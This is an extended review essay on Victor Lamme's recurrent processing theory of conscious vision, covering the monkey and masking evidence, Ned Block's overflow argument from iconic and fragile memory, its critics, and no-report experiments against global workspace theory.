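# The influence of Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory on the science of consciousness

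## What does recurrent processing theory claim, and where does it come from?

Recurrent processing theory is a neuroscientific theory of conscious perception, especially vision. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed it from 2000 onward, building on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Lamme holds that a person consciously sees something when signals travel back and forth within the brain's sensory areas. The person need not attend to it, remember it or be able to report it. Philosophers have since used the theory to argue that people experience more than they can report, experimenters have tested it against rival theories, and researchers have drawn on it to ask whether an AI system could be conscious.

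Much of the dispute depends on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two senses of "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the way a red cup looks. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Someone who sees the cup and says "red" has both. Lamme thinks phenomenal consciousness can occur without access.

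The main rival theories hold that consciousness requires more than activity in sensory areas. Lamme argued against their proponents at a public debate in 2022, and *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects the speakers' statements. Stanislas Dehaene spoke for global neuronal workspace theory. On this view, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-distance connections, spread over the parietal and prefrontal cortex, amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. The broadcast starts abruptly, in what Dehaene calls ignition. The workspace takes one content at a time, and other contents remain unconscious until it is free. Stephen Fleming spoke for higher-order theories, which require that the brain also represent or monitor its own sensory representation. In the less demanding versions, an automatic estimate of how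 reliable the sensory signal is would be enough, while others require a second representation of the whole content. Lamme's theory is first-order, meaning that a sensory representation can be conscious by itself.

### The four stages

Lamme divides the brain's response to an image into four stages. At first, signals run one way through successive levels of visual cortex, where neurons pick out features such as orientation, colour and motion. This lasts until about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. In the second stage the same one-way traffic reaches the frontal areas that prepare actions, at around 200 milliseconds. (Lamme's earlier estimate was faster. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme put each level at only 10 milliseconds and the whole brain at 100 to 150.)

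Recurrence begins in the third stage, also at around 200 milliseconds. Neurons at higher levels send signals back to lower ones, and the exchange repeats. A neuron that responds to a short line can now respond differently depending on whether the line belongs to an object or its background. In the fourth stage, the exchange spreads to frontal regions. Lamme identifies this spread with Dehaene's ignition and gives no time for it. The viewer can then hold the image in working memory and say what it was.

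Together the stages form a two-by-two scheme:

| | One-way (feedforward) | Back and forth (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow: visual areas** | Stage 1: extraction of features. Unconscious. | Stage 3: local recurrence, which groups features into objects. Phenomenal consciousness, or "seeing". |
| **Deep: up to frontal areas** | Stage 2: preparation of actions. Unconscious. | Stage 4: global recurrence, which allows memory and report. Access consciousness, or "knowing". |

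Attention determines how deep the signals go, shown in the table's rows, while consciousness depends on the column. The scheme therefore allows deep processing without experience, as when an unseen stimulus reaches frontal areas and triggers the inhibition of an action. It also allows experience without attention, which proponents of rival theories dispute.

### The monkey experiments

The oldest of the founding results concerns figure and ground. For *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse implanted electrodes in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The monkeys looked at a textured screen on which one region stood out as a figure because its texture differed from the ground in orientation or motion. A V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the visual field.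 The researchers kept the texture inside that patch identical on every trial and changed only whether the patch lay on the figure or on the ground, so any difference in firing had to come from the wider scene.

Awake monkeys showed such a difference, and it developed over space and time much as the perceived figure does. Under anaesthesia this context-dependent signal disappeared, but the same neurons kept their ordinary tuning, so the extraction of features survives the loss of consciousness.

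Anaesthetics have many effects besides removing consciousness, which limits what the comparison can prove. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* (2020) reported weak figure-ground signals, with a delay of 79 milliseconds, in monkeys given fentanyl, a painkiller that leaves consciousness intact. The animals in the 1998 experiment had received isoflurane, which abolishes consciousness. This contrast fits Lamme's interpretation, but the later recordings came from a higher visual area, V4, and the difference between areas may explain it instead.

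Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, avoided the problem by studying monkeys that were awake throughout. When the monkeys failed to detect a conspicuous figure, only the part of the V1 response after 100 milliseconds was weaker. Other evidence suggested that this late part depends on feedback from higher visual areas, so Supèr and colleagues proposed that recurrence helps bring a stimulus to a perceptual level.

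By Lamme's own account, a later finding inspired the theory. Some trials in such an experiment are catch trials, with no figure on the screen. Adding more of them raises a monkey's decision criterion, the amount of evidence it needs before it reports a figure. With a raised criterion, the late signal was present even on trials where the monkey reported nothing.

Lamme concluded that the monkey saw the figure even when it gave no sign of seeing it. The experimenters had changed the monkey's willingness to answer, and there is little reason to think that a few more blank trials would make a figure vanish from its sight. On this reading, the late signal tracks what the monkey sees, and the eye movement it makes to answer tracks what it decides. This interpretation is reasonable, but the data don't rule out that the late signal merely supplied unconscious evidence to the decision, in which case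 recurrence would not be enough for experience.

Dehaene prefers a different monkey experiment, which van Vugt, Roelfsema and colleagues published in 2018. They recorded from V1, V4 and prefrontal cortex while monkeys watched for a dot so faint that they saw it only some of the time. In Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene says that the visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported a dot, while prefrontal neurons ignited whenever the monkeys reported one, even if no dot had appeared. He infers that visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception. But a defender of Lamme would reject his assumption that the monkeys' reports measure what they saw.

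### Masking, and the case against the frontal lobes

In humans, much of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that the viewer never sees the first. According to Lamme's 2006 summary of this work, a masked image still briefly activates neurons in visual cortex and even in frontal and motor areas, but the mask cuts off the delayed activity that probably reflects feedback. Magnetic stimulation of the brain through the skull provides similar evidence. A pulse over early visual cortex disrupts awareness at about 100 milliseconds, while a pulse over higher areas disrupts it at an earlier point. This is the order one would expect if the pulses interrupted signals returning to V1.

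Lamme also relies on two masking studies by Fahrenfort and colleagues. In the first, from 2007, recurrent processing distinguished visible from invisible stimuli. Lamme cites the second, from 2012, to show that unconscious feedforward processing can go as far as activating the fusiform face area, a region that responds selectively to faces, even when the viewer sees no face.

Lamme acknowledges a confound. Recurrence always comes with longer activity in high-level neurons, and the length of that activity closely follows how visible a masked face is, so perhaps duration matters rather than recurrence. To test this, Lamme proposed blocking the feedback to V1 with a magnetic pulse while recording from face-selective cells.

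All this supports the claim that recurrence is necessary. The claim that *local* recurrence is sufficient needs a further argument, because recurrence and frontal involvement occur together in the clear cases of conscious sight. Lamme argues that masked stimuli can activate frontal neurons without producing experience, so frontal activity cannot be what matters, which leaves recurrence. Recurrence also makes connected neurons fire at the same time, which is when the connections between them change, so stimuli that evoke it can leave a lasting trace in the brain. Lamme sees no reason why frontal neurons should add anything to this.

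The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because workspace theorists hold that a stimulus becomes conscious only through ignition, a sustained and self-amplifying state, and not through just any frontal firing. A masked stimulus does not produce ignition. Masking therefore shows that brief frontal activity is not enough for experience, but it does not show whether recurrence must reach the frontal areas before experience occurs.

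A case of local recurrence alone would settle the matter, and Lamme thinks inattention provides one. In a version of an experiment by Scholte and colleagues, people watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels. Squares occasionally appeared in the textured background. Half of the participants said afterwards that they had seen no squares, yet recordings showed that the squares had evoked recurrent interactions between several of their visual areas. People reported the squares only when these interactions spread more widely.

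Dehaene and colleagues call this state "preconscious", and wrote in 2006 that science did not seem able to address whether it involves any experience. Lamme replies that people may have seen the squares and forgotten them. Unattended objects do leave a brief memory (later called fragile memory) that people can report if asked before the next image arrives.

### The feedforward sweep in vision science

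The theory calls the first one-way passage of signals the "feedforward sweep", a term now used well beyond the debate about consciousness. The term goes back to *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (Lamme and Roelfsema, 2000), a review of how soon neurons in different visual areas respond to an image. Lamme and Roelfsema found that activity rapidly reaches many areas, and that feedback and sideways connections then change what the neurons respond to. They wrote that the sweep was "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness" and that recurrence was necessary for awareness "in many cases", but they did not yet say that it was sufficient.

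Vision scientists can use the distinction without taking a view on consciousness. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, cite the 2000 review and write of a "bottom-up sweep", but they were studying how the brain recognises objects. Seventeen people watched sequences of 11 pictures, each on screen for 17 or 34 milliseconds, and said whether there had been a face. The researchers measured the magnetic fields of the participants' brains during the task and trained a classifier to identify from these measurements which picture a person was viewing.

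When each picture stayed on screen for half a second, the classifier told individual pictures apart best at 121 milliseconds. At 17 milliseconds per picture, this peak came earlier, at 96 milliseconds, perhaps because the following pictures cut the feedforward sweep short. The signal that separated faces from objects peaked later, at 197 milliseconds instead of 136. The paper interprets this delay as a sign of recurrent processing, which needs more time when the input is poor. It also reports signs of recurrence in the earliest signals that could be decoded, so the boundary between the sweep and later processing is less clear than a numbered list of stages suggests.

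### Is recurrence necessary, and is it enough?

The commentary *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) accepts Lamme's general framework, including the independence of attention and consciousness, but doubts both parts of his central claim, that recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. It may not be necessary, because a person may consciously perceive the gist of a scene, such as that it is a beach, through feedforward processing alone. It may also not be sufficient, because recordings show recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that the viewer does not consciously see.

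Lamme agrees that the feedforward sweep extracts gist. The table of commitments in Mudrik and colleagues lists scene gist, along with faces and objects, among what the sweep extracts unconsciously. The disagreement is about whether the gist a person experiences comes from the sweep or from the recurrence that normally follows it. Speed alone cannot settle this, because recurrence may occur even when pictures appear very quickly. Participants in the study by Mohsenzadeh and colleagues detected faces well above chance at 17 milliseconds per picture, a rate that should leave little room for feedback, and their brains still showed the late signal that the researchers attribute to recurrence.

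The doubt about sufficiency is harder to answer. Lamme usually answers that a missing report does not prove a missing experience, since the viewer may have been too cautious or may have forgotten. This works for the monkeys and for inattention. The commentary, however, cites perceptual suppression, in which an object in plain view disappears from sight, for instance because the other eye receives a competing image. In the 2006 article, Lamme lists this kind of rivalry between the eyes among the true manipulations of conscious experience, separate from the cases where only the report may have failed, so he can hardly give the same answer here. He could reply that recurrence for suppressed objects is too weak, since he writes of recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", but the article does not say what strength is sufficient.

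Work on mice gives a further reason for caution about inferring experience from activity in visual cortex. Researchers once tied changes in early visual responses during rivalry between images directly to conscious perception. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports that in five anaesthetised mice, a competing image still strongly suppressed the response of 127 cells to their target. The experiment did not isolate recurrent signals, so it does not refute Lamme, but it shows that a signal that looks like a correlate of seeing can persist when the animal is unconscious.

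Lamme replies more generally that neuroscience should help determine what counts as consciousness. People learned to call dolphins mammals despite their appearance, and might likewise learn to call recurrent processing conscious even when the viewer denies seeing anything. Taken as a definition, this would make recurrent processing sufficient for consciousness by definition alone. Lamme says that the definition may turn out to be wrong and should be judged by how well it explains the phenomena. In its support, he says that recurrence binds the output of 30 to 40 visual areas into one scene and goes beyond the physical stimulus to an interpretation of it, as conscious vision does. He also predicts that, if all recurrent processing is conscious and changes the brain, people who learn from a stimulus they cannot report should learn the colour as it would appear to them, not the wavelength of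 the light.

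## How did Ned Block use Lamme's work to argue that we experience more than we can report?

Block used memory experiments to argue for experience without report, which Lamme had argued for mainly from brain recordings. After a picture disappears, people can answer questions about almost any part of it, though they could not have listed all the parts. Block infers that they experienced more than they could report. He calls this overflow, meaning that phenomenal consciousness holds more than cognitive access can take up. Much of his evidence came from Lamme's laboratory, and Lamme's theory provided an accompanying account of the brain.

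### Sperling's letters

The psychologist George Sperling published the founding experiment in 1960. Participants saw three rows of four letters for at most half a second. When they had to name all the letters, they placed about 4.3 correctly, according to the philosopher Ian Phillips's *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011). On other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report. Participants named about three letters from that row, whichever row it was. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, they must have kept information about all three, or roughly nine letters. This advantage over naming all the letters faded within about 300 milliseconds.

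Participants also insisted that they had seen more letters than they could name. Sperling believed them and wrote that "more is seen than can be remembered". Psychologists call the brief store behind this performance iconic memory. Because it might be little more than an afterimage, later researchers wanted to know whether anything similar survives a longer delay.

### The Amsterdam experiments

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, showed people a textured display containing rectangles, then a blank grey screen for 1,600 milliseconds, then a second display. People had to say whether a rectangle had changed orientation, which they are usually bad at. They did better with a retro-cue, a signal during the blank that pointed to where a change might occur. The cue helped at any time during the blank but not after it, as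 if the second display had overwritten a large memory of the first.

Landman and colleagues thought of this memory as a long-lasting form of iconic memory. The name "fragile" came from Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, who treated it as a third store, between iconic memory and ordinary working memory. A trial in their first experiment ran like this:

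1. A display of 4, 8, 16 or 32 rectangles, each horizontal or vertical, appeared for 250 milliseconds.
2. The screen went blank, for two seconds in most conditions.
3. A cue marked the place of one rectangle. It came 10 milliseconds after the display had vanished (testing iconic memory), 1,000 milliseconds after (the retro-cue), or only once the second display was already on screen (testing working memory).
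4. The participant said whether the marked rectangle in the second display had turned. It had done so on half of the trials.

All the other rectangles turned by 90 degrees every time, so that nobody could succeed by remembering the overall pattern.

The researchers estimated how many items people remembered using psychologist Nelson Cowan's formula: K = N × (h − f). N is the number of items shown, h is the hit rate (how often people report a change when there is one), and f is the false-alarm rate (how often they report a change when there is none). The formula assumes that a person remembers K of the N items, always answers correctly about those, and guesses "change" with probability g about the rest. Then h = K/N + (1 − K/N)g and f = (1 − K/N)g, so subtracting f from h removes the guesses and leaves K/N. For example, with made-up scores for 8 items, someone who is equally accurate whether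 or not there is a change has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 3.2 items if they are right 70% of the time, and 8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 6.4 if they are right 90% of the time.

The published estimates show a similar gap. When the cue came with the second display, capacity was about four items. A retro-cue about doubled capacity for displays of eight items and added at least ten items for larger displays. In another experiment, the researchers delayed the retro-cue by up to 5.5 seconds. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block reports that capacity for displays of eight rectangles was seven after one second, six after 2.5 seconds and five after four seconds, while working memory capacity stayed at four.

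Afterimages cannot explain the retro-cue advantage, because a flash of light before the cue removed the extra iconic memory that strong afterimages provide but left the advantage intact. New, irrelevant rectangles shown in the same places eliminated it. The size of the advantage is less certain. Participants in the main experiments of Sligte and colleagues had practised for three hours, and training raised their scores. Another laboratory found an advantage of only 30 to 40%, compared with at least 80% in Amsterdam. Block attributes the difference to that laboratory's use of colours and odd shapes that are easier to confuse.

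### The argument and the "mesh"

Block set out the argument at length in 2007, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, and defended it again in 2011. In outline:

1. Before the cue arrives, the brain holds specific information about nearly all the items, because people do well whichever one the cue marks.
2. This information is conscious, because people say that they saw all the items and kept an image of them.
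3. Cognitive access depends on working memory, which takes only about four items.
4. So people are conscious of more items than they can access at one time.

Block's conclusion allows that people could access any particular item they experience, though not all of them. He compares this to a lottery in which any ticket could win but not everyone can. He thinks critics such as the psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett miss this when they treat overflow as a belief in experiences that nobody could ever access.

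The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Block supports with neuroscience. If local recurrence in the visual areas underlies experience, and a network including the frontal areas underlies access, then the memory results are to be expected, since the visual areas can hold many items at once and the frontal network picks up a few. Block calls this fit between psychology and neuroscience a "mesh", and counts it in favour of the view that experience and access have different bases. Later work from Amsterdam improved the fit. Brain imaging showed lasting traces of the remembered items in the visual area V4, and a magnetic pulse over the right prefrontal cortex reduced working memory but not fragile memory.

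However, a workspace theorist can accept all of this, including that the visual areas store many items and the frontal network takes up a few, and still hold that only those few are conscious. The brain data help locate the two kinds of memory but don't show which of them a person experiences. Block's mesh argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already has a reason, such as Lamme's, to connect local recurrence with experience.

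In their 2008 paper, Sligte, Lamme and colleagues cautiously suggest that fragile memory could offer a way to study "perception without immediate cognitive access". They say researchers still need to show that the stored items are perceptual rather than unconscious, and to link the store to recurrent processing. Their only evidence for that link is that the memory lasts a long time, which suggests reverberating activity. They leave confirmation to physiological measurements.

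### Are the extra items conscious?

Cohen and Dennett deny the second premise. They hold that the brain stores the items unconsciously until the cue draws attention to one of them, which then becomes conscious. Block answers that there is no independent evidence for an unconscious visual store this detailed. He cites one direct test, by Soto and colleagues, in which people saw a masked grid and then compared its tilt with that of a second grid two or five seconds later. When they said they had seen nothing, they were right only slightly more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Block thinks a memory this weak could not hold five rectangles for four seconds.

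Phillips (2016) points out in *No watershed for overflow* that the comparison is unfair to the critics. Soto's grid was on screen for about 17 milliseconds before a strong mask, whereas the Amsterdam rectangles stayed for at least 250 milliseconds and no mask followed. People also knew that the rectangles had been there. One would therefore expect unconscious information about the rectangles' orientation to be much stronger than any trace of a grid that people had not noticed.

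Phillips also objects that someone who only has to answer "changed" or "unchanged" can do well by drawing on information that never becomes conscious. He cites a study in which people recognised kaleidoscope patterns more accurately, over 80% of the time, when a second task had distracted them. Block responds with an Amsterdam experiment in which people also had to pick the original object out of four. By this stricter measure, they retained about four objects with a retro-cue and just over one without it. Block admits that unconscious information could in principle guide this choice too, but finds that explanation less plausible.

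In 2012 Vandenbroucke and colleagues, again in Amsterdam, looked for evidence that the stored items were conscious. They used Kanizsa figures, in which discs with missing wedges make viewers see the edges of a shape that isn't there. Participants saw eight figures for half a second and then had to detect a change in one of them. They remembered figures that produced the illusion better than control figures, and this benefit was larger for fragile memory than for working memory. The benefit shrank when the researchers matched the brightness of the figures and background, which weakens the illusion. The researchers argued that the illusion requires conscious perception, so fragile memory must be conscious.

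Phillips accepts that fragile memory contains the illusory shapes but rejects the last step. Other experiments and studies of patients with neglect, who fail to notice things on one side, suggest that the brain can begin to form such shapes without consciousness. Vandenbroucke and colleagues acknowledged some of this evidence and proposed that basic grouping can occur unconsciously while the explicit formation of a figure cannot. But then basic grouping might account for the memory benefit. The experiment shows that fragile memory holds processed images rather than raw input, but it does not establish the second premise.

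### Could people have seen only "some letters"?

If the details were unconscious, critics still have to explain why people say they saw everything. Cohen and Dennett suggest that the experience was generic, meaning that people saw that there were letters everywhere without seeing them as particular letters. The psychologist Sid Kouider and colleagues add that people may see scattered fragments and take them for complete letters. In their version of Sperling's experiment, some arrays contained a rotated or mirrored letter. People sometimes reported it as a normal letter when it was in a row the tone had not picked.

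Block objects that this experiment used faint letters followed by a mask, which left little iconic memory to study. Participants recalled only 1.47 letters from a cued row, against about 3.5 in the usual version, and the rate of errors from the illusion was just 10 to 15%. He also finds it hard to understand what it would be like to see a grid of letters with no specific shapes, or a long rectangle that is neither upright nor flat. Block (2008) had already defended specific experience against the generic alternative in *Overflow, access, and attention*, a reply to 32 commentators.

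This appeal to what one can imagine is not very persuasive. Phillips points out that Block himself argued in 1983 that a picture need not be definite in every respect. Everyday examples occur at the edge of the visual field, and people can also judge the average size or orientation of a group of objects. So generic experience is at least possible. It is unclear whether participants in these experiments have it, since their reports seldom distinguish "I saw twelve letters" from "I saw which letter each of the twelve was".

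A 2014 experiment by Bronfman and colleagues had the same problem. People memorised letters from one row of a coloured array and also judged whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar. Judging the colours did not make them worse at remembering the letters. Since the brain must register individual colours to judge their variety, Bronfman and colleagues concluded that people had experienced those colours. Phillips replies that people may have registered the individual colours unconsciously and experienced only an impression of variety. Both sides can agree on what the brain represents at each step and still disagree about which step is conscious. Phillips thinks they can only rely on introspection for now.

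### Is there a separate fragile store?

Block and the critics discussed so far picture visual memory as a series of stores, each smaller than the one before. Gross and Flombaum reject this picture in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*. They point out that Cowan's formula assumes that memory has a fixed number of slots, that an item is either in a slot or lost, and that people always answer correctly about an item in a slot.

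Experiments count against these assumptions. When people had to indicate a remembered colour on a colour wheel, their answers became less precise as the number of items grew, which should not happen if each item is either fully stored or not stored at all. In another study, the estimated capacity depended on the size of the change in the second display, and was zero for some changes, even though the second display cannot affect how many items a person stored before it appeared.

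On their alternative account, memory represents each item with some uncertainty, which grows as items compete, rather than storing items in a fixed number of slots. A retro-cue helps because the person can ignore the other positions and because attention can protect the marked item before the second display interferes with it. A cue that appears with the second display comes too late for attention to protect the item. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* (2021) notes that memory researchers widely assume retro-cues work within working memory, which fits this account, and presents fragile memory as a rival proposal.

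Block's best reply is that distraction during the first display impairs working memory considerably but fragile memory only slightly, which suggests that they are different kinds of memory. Gross and Flombaum answer that the retro-cue may make up for the attention that was missing earlier. That does not obviously explain why a pulse over the prefrontal cortex should spare performance with a retro-cue, so some evidence for two systems remains. But if the formula is wrong, the figures of seven and four can't be read as the number of items remembered. The brain may hold some imprecise information about every rectangle before the cue, and overflow would then need a measure other than the number of items.

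### Can a cue create an experience afterwards?

Sperling's calculation adds up letters from different trials, which is valid only if a person who heard the high tone would have experienced the letters the same way on hearing the low one. Phillips doubts this, because later events can change how people perceive earlier ones. If two discs move towards each other and cross, a sound at about the moment they meet can make them seem to bounce apart, and Gross and Flombaum note that this happens even when the sound comes 150 milliseconds after they meet. Sperling's tone may likewise help to determine which letters people see, in which case his results don't require anyone to have experienced nine of them.

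Sergent and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2013. People saw a faint striped patch better when their attention was drawn to its location 100 to 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared. This supports Phillips's explanation of Sperling's results. Phillips thinks the same explanation is far less plausible for the Amsterdam experiments, where the cue comes at least a second after the display, and there he relies on his objection about forced choices instead.

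A defender of Lamme could reconcile the 2013 result with his theory by supposing that the late cue triggered local recurrence for the first time. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), including Sergent, tried to rule out this explanation in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*. They flashed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked it. About a fifth of a second later, participants heard a spoken word that was either related to the written one ("porcupine" after "hedgehog") or unrelated ("automaton"). Participants then tried to name the written word. In the first experiment, they also said whether it was in capitals and rated how visible it had been.

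After a correction for guessing, the related cue helped people name the word and tell whether there had been one. It did not help them report whether the word was in capitals or, in a second experiment, whether it had appeared above or below the centre of the screen. In the second experiment, people who named the word correctly also knew its position 98.5% of the time after an unrelated cue, but 85.7% after a related one. The related cue had apparently added cases in which people recognised a word without knowing where it had been.

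The researchers next tested whether people had glimpsed a few letters, such as "edg", and worked out the rest from "porcupine". They played the written word itself aloud to 72 new participants, either before or after the masks. If people were only combining clues, the order should not matter. But hearing the word before the masks improved both detection and the judgement of capitals, while hearing it afterwards improved only detection.

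Block's critics take the study to show that a cue can bring stored information into consciousness after the stimulus has gone, which is what they suppose happens in the Amsterdam task. But the delay in the study was much shorter than it is there, and the cue recovered a meaning rather than an orientation.

The result poses a more basic difficulty for Lamme. He holds that masks cut off local recurrence, in which case his theory allows no consciousness of a masked word. Yet people became conscious of the word after it had been masked. Rimsky Robert and colleagues call this a challenge to the theory but "not definitive proof". They have good reason to be cautious, because they did not record brain activity and so infer the loss of recurrence from earlier work on masking. Also, even after a related cue, people who named the word were usually right about its visual details, which suggests that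 the masks often left some of the sensory trace intact.

The researchers also describe an extension of the theory that could fit their results. The masks might have prevented recurrence in higher areas too, such as the temporal visual areas, and the spoken word might then have started it there. Conscious recognition would still depend on local recurrence, but in areas that represent words rather than lines and edges. They consider this less straightforward than the workspace explanation. The brain had already represented the word's meaning unconsciously, and it is unclear what further recurrence would have to add to make that meaning conscious. Lamme can cite the figure-ground recordings for early vision, but he has no comparable experiment on the meanings of words.

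## How has the theory fared in no-report experiments, surveys and tests against rivals?

Most experiments on consciousness compare trials on which people say they saw something with trials on which they say they saw nothing. This comparison puts Lamme's theory at a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain that people who see a stimulus and have to report it are also likely to hold it in memory, categorise it and judge it with more confidence, which they can't do with a stimulus they missed. If the frontal lobes do this extra work, they will be more active on "seen" trials even if they contribute nothing to seeing.

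Lamme, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Melanie Wilke and Stefan Frässle argued in *No-report paradigms* (2015) that the demand for reports had biased the search for the neural basis of experience for decades. In a no-report paradigm, researchers infer what a person experiences from signs such as eye movements, rather than from reports. Ideally, according to *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), they first check these signs against people's reports and then use them without reports.

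### Frontal activity when nobody has to answer

Frässle and colleagues ran a no-report experiment with binocular rivalry in 2014. They showed one eye stripes drifting left and the other eye stripes drifting right, so that people saw first one direction and then the other. The eyes slowly follow whichever motion the person sees and then jerk back, which reveals the perceived direction. In the brain scanner, participants either reported each switch or simply watched. When they only watched, the frontal activity linked to rivalry almost vanished, according to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal areas serve report and introspection rather than perception.

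Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, used a different method, which also shows what happens when people miss the stimulus. Eighteen people watched an array of 400 short white lines. About once a second the lines turned, sometimes forming a square or a diamond, and sometimes three or four of them became red. The new pattern lasted either 300 milliseconds, long enough for people to notice it about 98% of the time, or 16 milliseconds, after which the next turn of the lines masked it completely. (The researchers excluded five other volunteers who had occasionally detected the red lines at 16 milliseconds.)

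In some blocks participants pressed a button for diamonds, and in others for three red lines. The researchers analysed only the responses to squares and to four red lines, which never required a button press. Someone looking for diamonds still had to tell a square from a diamond, whereas someone looking for red lines could ignore the square. Electrodes on the scalp gave these average responses, in microvolts, after subtraction of the response to random patterns:

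| | Seen, relevant to the task | Seen, irrelevant | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square, 200–240 ms** | −3.19 | −1.58 | None |
| **Square, 380–480 ms** | 7.72 | None | None |
| **Red lines, 200–240 ms** | −5.77 | −3.56 | None |
| **Red lines, 380–480 ms** | 8.28 | 1.73 | 1.31 if relevant, otherwise none |

The later response is the P3b, which workspace theorists have sometimes taken for the neural signature of consciousness, as the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch notes in *A new low*. It disappeared when people saw the square but did not need it for their task. The earlier response, over the back of the head, appeared whenever people saw the stimulus. This is roughly what Lamme would expect. However, the earlier response was also larger for relevant stimuli, and Pitts and colleagues leave open whether it reflects awareness or attention to objects. The P3b is also strongest over the middle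 and back of the scalp, so its absence does not rule out prefrontal activity.

Unlike Lamme, Pitts and colleagues call a percept conscious only if the person could report it when asked. In an earlier experiment, they showed people a shape more than 200 times during another task. About half of the participants did not notice it, but their brains still responded to its contours at 160 to 220 milliseconds. Pitts and colleagues call this response "pre-conscious", whereas Lamme could take it as a sign of experience. Removing the report from an experiment therefore separates seeing from reporting, but it cannot show whether people have experiences that they would be unable to report.

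### Does the frontal cortex still follow what people see?

Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues replied to Frässle's study in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (2014), warning against excluding relevant evidence. Electrodes inside the brain can detect activity that a scanner misses. Researchers could use prefrontal recordings to decode which image a monkey was seeing, even though the monkeys only watched and had never learned to tell the images apart for a task. Block discusses these recordings in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019) and accepts that both the switches in rivalry and the images themselves produce detectable activity in frontal cortex without any report.

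Block does not conclude that frontal cortex produces the experience. A monkey that spends hours looking at stripes may start to think about them, and its thoughts may change whenever the stripes seem to change direction. Prefrontal electrodes could be picking up these thoughts. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem, and it applies equally to people lying in a scanner with nothing to do. He wants to replace no-report experiments with "no-cognition" experiments, which would prevent such thoughts. He also cautions that, because the whole brain is interconnected, a sensitive enough method might decode anything from any part of it.

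The objection is sound and still applies. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings from inside the human brain, acknowledges that the no-report studies it covers separate experience from outward reports but not from silent judgements. But the objection also makes Lamme's claim harder to test, since his supporters can attribute any frontal signal that follows perception to thinking. Timing might help to test it, if the signal came too late to be part of seeing. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that, for gratings at the limit of visibility, prefrontal activity began to differ between seen and unseen trials at about 230 milliseconds. That is no later than the visual response Pitts and colleagues associate with awareness.

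The evidence from visual cortex is also mixed. In *A new no-report paradigm*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) recorded from face-selective regions in monkeys and inferred from eye movements what the animals saw. Many neurons followed the perceived image without any report, which fits Lamme's theory. But the researchers could also decode the suppressed image from the same region on single trials, so the presence of an image in a high-level visual area is not enough for experience. Lamme would have to show that only the perceived image takes part in sufficiently strong recurrence.

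### Two ways to miss a triangle

Lamme's theory predicts that a mask stops local recurrence, whereas a lapse of attention only prevents its spread to frontal areas. Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this in 2017 with the illusory shapes of Kanizsa figures. They produced lapses of attention with the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that follows within a few hundred milliseconds. The researchers could tell from brain activity whether a figure shown during the blink formed the illusory shape, but not when the figure was masked.

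Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, point out that the masks behind that result may simply have been a stronger manipulation than the attentional blink, because the masks reduced people almost to guessing and the blink did not. In a control experiment with weaker masks, some trace of the illusion had appeared under masking too.

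Noorman and colleagues, including Fahrenfort, therefore made the two conditions equally hard. Thirty people looked for illusory triangles in two black targets among red distractors. The second target came either 900 milliseconds after the first or only 200 to 300, which caused the blink. The researchers adjusted the contrast of the masks until people did as badly with a masked target as during the blink. People's confidence was also an equally good guide to their accuracy in both conditions. A classifier trained on brain responses to the first target then tried to decode the second:

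- **At 75 to 95 milliseconds**, it could decode the pattern's local contrast, and neither masking nor the blink made much difference.
- **At 200 to 250 milliseconds**, it could decode the illusory triangle, mainly from electrodes over the back of the head. Masking reduced this signal more than the blink did.
- **At 375 to 475 milliseconds**, it could again decode the triangle, but masking and the blink now did equal damage, matching their effects on people's answers.

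This is good evidence that the brain can assemble a shape with little attention, although the blink also weakened the signal at 200 to 250 milliseconds. It also shows that the amount of sensory integration can differ even when people's answers are equally accurate. Lamme can say that people experienced more during the blink than they could report. Workspace theorists expect the same pattern because their theory also allows local recurrence without attention. But they regard the integrated triangle as unconscious until it reaches the workspace.

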